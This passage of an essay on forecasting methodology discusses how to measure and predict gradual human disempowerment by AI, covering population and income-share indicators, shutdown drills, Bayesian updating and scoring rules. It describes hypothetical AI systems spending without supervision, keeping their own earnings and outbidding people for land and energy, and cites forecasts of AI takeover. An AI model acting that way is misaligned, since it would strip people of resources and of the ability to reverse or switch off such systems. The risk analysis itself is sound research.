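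Published forecasts rarely state these inputs separately, but Andrew Critch, who devised the production web, came close to doing so in 2024. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) quotes him as giving a 50 per cent chance that people gradually cede control of the Earth to AI in a way that leads to extinction. He placed 40 of those 50 percentage points between 2030 and 2040, and expected the last people to die between 2040 and 2050. The loss would then take at most 20 years, so at least a quarter of it would fall within some five-year period. A rule of 10 per cent in five years would therefore count this loss, although Critch calls the process gradual. His 50 per cent is ten times the 5 per cent in the example, and is also a personal judgement.

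*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, applies the same separation to jobs. Economists surveyed from October 2025 to February 2026 gave an average chance of 14 per cent to a scenario in which AI, by 2030, outperforms people at many tasks and can run a business as well as a competent chief executive. Their median forecast was that, in that scenario, American labour force participation, the share of adults who work or are looking for work, would fall from 62.6 per cent in 2025 to 59.1 per cent in 2030 and 55 per cent in 2050.

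The economists attributed roughly half of that fall in participation to AI, or 3.8 percentage points by 2050. Multiplied by the 14 per cent chance, this is about half a point, which would be easy to miss in a single average forecast. Reporting the chance and the path separately keeps the 3.8-point effect visible. It also shows how uncertain the path is, since the economists' 80 per cent range for participation in 2050 ran from 45.5 to 61 per cent.

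### Questions that register slow harm

The simplest way to improve existing questions is to ask about several observation windows at once. Suppose a forecaster gives a 4 per cent chance that world population falls by at least 10 per cent within some five-year period before 2100, and a 12 per cent chance that it does so within some 25-year period. Every fall that meets the first condition also meets the second, so the difference, 8 per cent, is the chance of a fall that meets only the second. Asking both questions also exposes inconsistent answers, since the 25-year probability cannot be lower than the five-year one.

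Metaculus' tournament *Forecasting Our World in Data: The Next 100 Years* is a partial precedent. It had 30 questions about slow-moving quantities over several periods up to 2122. Participants expected a world population of around 8 or 9 billion in 2122, with some chance of as many as 20 billion. Forecasts for several dates show the expected trajectory, but an expected population of 8 billion is compatible with a small chance of a collapse. Questions about slow harm therefore also need to cover the probability of low outcomes.

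Even a 25-year window misses a decline of less than about 0.4 per cent a year. Measuring the loss from the highest population so far avoids this, because it counts the whole decline, however slow. The measure takes its starting point from economists' peak-to-trough method but does not require a trough. For example, a forecasting question could be whether world population in 2150 will be at least 30 per cent below its peak.

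Low birth rates could produce that result without any displacement, so the question also needs to measure loss against a projection published beforehand. Suppose demographers project a decline of 0.5 per cent a year because people choose to have fewer children, and the population actually shrinks by 2 per cent a year. After 50 years it is 64 per cent below its starting level but 53 per cent below the projection. The second figure excludes the decline that demographers expected but still includes births that do not happen because people have lost land or income.

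The question has to name one edition of the projection. If demographers revise their figures every few years, each revision builds some of the harm into the baseline, as happens when excess deaths are measured against a moving baseline. An old projection can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to displacement, and the economists' survey shows how large this error can be. The Congressional Budget Office expects American participation to be about 62.2 per cent in 2050. The economists' forecast of 55 per cent is 7.2 points lower, but they attribute only 3.8 points of their forecast decline to AI. A forecaster who attributed the whole gap to AI would overstate its effect by nearly a factor of two. Asking forecasters how much of a gap they attribute to AI, as this survey did, is an imperfect remedy but better than assuming the answer.

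Population measures may still change too late to be useful, so forecasters should also estimate the date after which people can no longer reverse the process. Nobody can observe that date directly, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* suggests what to look for. It divides permanent disempowerment into three steps: AI takes over important decisions, people's influence erodes, and realistic ways of restoring it disappear. Each step needs its own evidence, and the last is not complete while people still have the right to overrule AI, other ways of doing the work, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

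Forecasters could test some of these conditions with a question such as whether, in 2040, most large economies will be able to run their electricity grids and payment systems for 30 days without advanced AI. Governments could answer it by holding drills. A failed drill would be strong evidence that reversal had become harder, although a successful one would not prove that a government would dare to switch the AI off in a crisis.

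### Quantities that might change first

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking people's influence directly. Their economic measures include the separate shares of output that go to workers and to AI, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes. For culture, they suggest comparing how much widely consumed content people create with how much AI creates. For politics, they suggest tracking AI's role in policymaking and security, and using the complexity of legislation as a rough guide to whether people can understand it.

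These measures vary in quality. Legislation can become more complex without AI, and a company can report that a manager made a decision even if the manager approved whatever the AI recommended. The labour share, the part of income paid to workers, is easier to use because statisticians already publish it. Kulveit and colleagues say it has stayed around 60 per cent of output in the United States for over a century. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) cites a fall of about 5 percentage points in the labour share of companies worldwide between 1975 and 2012. The figures cover different places and parts of the economy, but both imply slow change compared with the AI scenarios.

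The labour share in companies fell by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year. At that pace, a labour share of 60 per cent would take at least 300 years to disappear. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* also models a 10-point increase in the share of private-sector tasks that machines do, which would lower that sector's labour share by 10 points, as much as 50 to 100 years of decline at the past pace. A fall of one point a year for several years would therefore stand out, but people could still dispute its cause.

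In the first few years of data, a fall in people's share of income may look the same whether or not displacement follows. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) models an economy in which AI's share of income rises at first even if AI remains a tool. As long as production still needs human thought, its scarcity limits what AI can add, and AI's share later shrinks. If production no longer needs human thought, AI's share of the work of thinking approaches 100 per cent. If AI systems also control their own earnings, instead of passing them to human owners, the human part of the economy gradually shrinks towards nothing.

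The labour share can also fall without any loss to people as a whole, if they own the machines that replace their work. The human share of income is more relevant. It includes the wages, profits and public payments that people receive and can spend as they choose. Even that share is a poor measure of living standards. Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment when people stay wealthy but control a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. The price of food and housing relative to ordinary incomes might reveal this before deaths rose.

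All these measures depend on somebody continuing to collect the data. Open Philanthropy notes that a government agency's figures may be reliable when a forecast is made but not when it falls due. This is a particular danger with disempowerment, because a state that needs its citizens less also has less reason to count their income accurately. Independent researchers should therefore keep their own records of the most important data series.

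### Where trends hold and where they break

Forecasters need a way to project these quantities, and results from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament allow a comparison of some methods. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the participants with two simple algorithms, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat either algorithm. The median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change forecast, but it did not beat the trend forecast.

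The institute explains that many questions concerned either slow-moving quantities that continued their trends or unlikely events that did not happen. Participants did badly on climate technology partly because they expected faster change than occurred. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

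The participants made the opposite mistake about AI, underestimating its progress. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts gave them 24.6 per cent. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in July 2025. Superforecasters had given only a 2.3 per cent chance of this happening by then. The participants' judgement seems least reliable about AI progress, which is the subject a displacement forecast depends on most.

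Trend extrapolation works while the causes behind a trend continue, but fails when a new cause takes over, because the past figures contain no information about the new cause. In 1910, for example, the number of working horses in the United States was rising, and extrapolating that trend would not have predicted that tractors and lorries would replace most of them.

A trend forecast can have a good record in ordinary years and still miss the start of a decline. If a stable quantity has a 2 per cent chance each year of starting a lasting decline, a forecast of no change for the coming year will be right 98 per cent of the time, and will usually be right three years in a row. The two-part forecast uses the trend as the baseline for measuring losses and the hazard rate to estimate the chance of a break from that trend. Once a decline has started, forecasters can use its own trend to estimate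 its speed.

### The objection that the inputs are guesses

Event-based statistics have an important advantage over the displacement part of the forecast because data constrain them. Anyone who doubts Steinhardt's 2 per cent a year can check his list and propose a different count. The 5 per cent chance of displacement affects the answer more than any other input, but nobody can check it this way. Discussion among experts is unlikely to settle it either, given how little it changed minds in the tournament Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues described.

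Leaving displacement out of a forecast is also a guess, because it amounts to giving displacement a chance of zero. Zero is harder to defend than 5 per cent or even 0.5 per cent, since displacement has happened to other species and AI is new. The estimate for events also depends on assumptions for which there is little data. For example, changing the exponent from 1 to 0.6 adds 3.4 percentage points to the expected loss from events, slightly more than the whole displacement part contributes.

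The critics are still right to worry about this reply, because if every imaginable harm deserves a chance above zero, a forecaster can add enough of them to outweigh the data. A reasonable standard would include a slow harm only if it has a known mechanism and some precedent, and would publish its contribution separately. Readers who reject the displacement input can subtract it and keep the 4.6 per cent from events.

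Evidence can also change the inputs over time. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 5 per cent chance that displacement has begun. The forecaster expects a rapid ten-year fall in the human share of income with 80 per cent probability if it has, and with 15 per cent probability if it has not. If the fall occurs, the chance of displacement rises to

(0.05 × 0.8)/(0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.15)

or 22 per cent. If it does not occur, the chance drops to about 1 per cent. The 15 per cent matters a great deal here. If harmless automation would produce the same fall half the time, observing it would raise the chance only to 8 per cent. These conditional probabilities are also judgements, but stating them in advance prevents a forecaster from treating every result as confirmation.

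*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes a way to choose the most informative questions. Teams draw conditional trees, which divide a distant outcome into earlier events that people can check within a few years. In the paper's example, the branches depend on whether AI becomes good at programming and whether economic growth accelerates, and the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 ranges from 1 to 20 per cent across them.

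The evidence ratio of a question is how much its answer changes the average forecast, divided by how much forecasters still disagree once they know the answer. Suppose forecasters give displacement an average chance of 12 per cent if the human share of income has fallen sharply by 2035, and 3 per cent if it has not. If the standard deviations of their forecasts in these two cases are 6 and 2 points, which average 4, the ratio is 9/4, or 2.25. A question about the winner of a baseball championship would score close to zero. The ratio measures what would change forecasters' minds, which can help find the source of a disagreement but does not show that they would be right to change them.

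### The objection that nobody can score the forecasts in time

Many of the people who make a 50-year forecast will be dead before it can be fully scored, so forecasters have little reason to take care and no chance to learn from their mistakes. This is a serious objection to long forecasts, although some have now been scored. Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change over 5, 10 and 25 years. The last of these periods ended in 2022.

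Specialists predicted the spread of nuclear weapons better than generalists did, but they predicted border changes no better, even in the short run. Accuracy also fell faster with time on borders. The specialists' advantage on nuclear weapons depends partly on luck, since it would have disappeared if a nuclear war had broken out before 2022. Tetlock and colleagues also acknowledge small samples, a flawed probability scale and a rushed schedule. Their "slow-motion" variables were rare changes of status, such as becoming a nuclear power, rather than steady declines. The study is therefore better evidence that experts can sometimes estimate a hazard rate than that they can predict how fast a displacement will proceed.

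Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose ways to score long-run forecasts without waiting 25 years. Their main proposal is reciprocal scoring, which rewards teams of accurate forecasters for predicting each other's median answer, much as in the 2022 tournament. The teams learn within days how well they did. The organisers also pair each long-run question with indicators that people can check soon. In a good set, the indicators are strongly linked to the distant outcome but overlap little with one another, so each adds new information.

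Shared errors remain a problem, a limitation noted in the proposal. If all the other forecasters think only of sudden catastrophes, one who includes slow harm will lose points for disagreeing. One suggested remedy is an exercise in which each of two teams predicts where the other expects forecasters to be surprised. This might bring slow harm into the discussion, but only if some participants have thought of it.

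*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) offers a related solution for betting markets. After each forecast, the market has a fixed probability of closing. When it closes, it pays most participants according to how close they came to the last forecast, which was made by someone who had seen all the earlier ones. This rewards people for revealing what they know, even if nobody ever learns the outcome. However, the last forecaster knows only what the others revealed, so the market can't supply evidence about displacement that nobody has.

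When outcomes become known, the scoring rule should penalize misplaced certainty. The widely used Brier score is based on squared error, so if displacement happens, a forecaster who gave it a 0.1 per cent chance gets a penalty only about a tenth larger than one who gave it 5 per cent. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock prefer a score based on the logarithm of the probability, which gives the same two forecasts penalties of 6.9 and 3.0. A forecast of exactly zero would receive an infinite penalty, so forecasters would have good reason not to rule out slow harm completely.

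They respond to the loss of accuracy over long periods by arguing that governments may not need accurate 50-year forecasts. They cite economic simulations in which policymakers could often rely on short-run forecasts, as long as they could adjust their decisions when new data arrived. To estimate how useful a forecast is, they multiply its accuracy by a measure of how much warning it gives. The most useful forecasts look 5 to 10 years ahead if accuracy fades quickly, and 20 to 40 years ahead if it fades slowly. They describe the curves behind these ranges as hypothetical and their estimates of the overall benefits as guesswork.

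The reply works for displacement only while people can still change course. Suppose they might lose that ability in 15 years. A five-year forecast updated every year could fail to show the danger until it was too late to act, if it covered only population. Short-run forecasts would then also have to cover the results of shutdown drills, the human share of income and the chance that reversal will soon become impossible.
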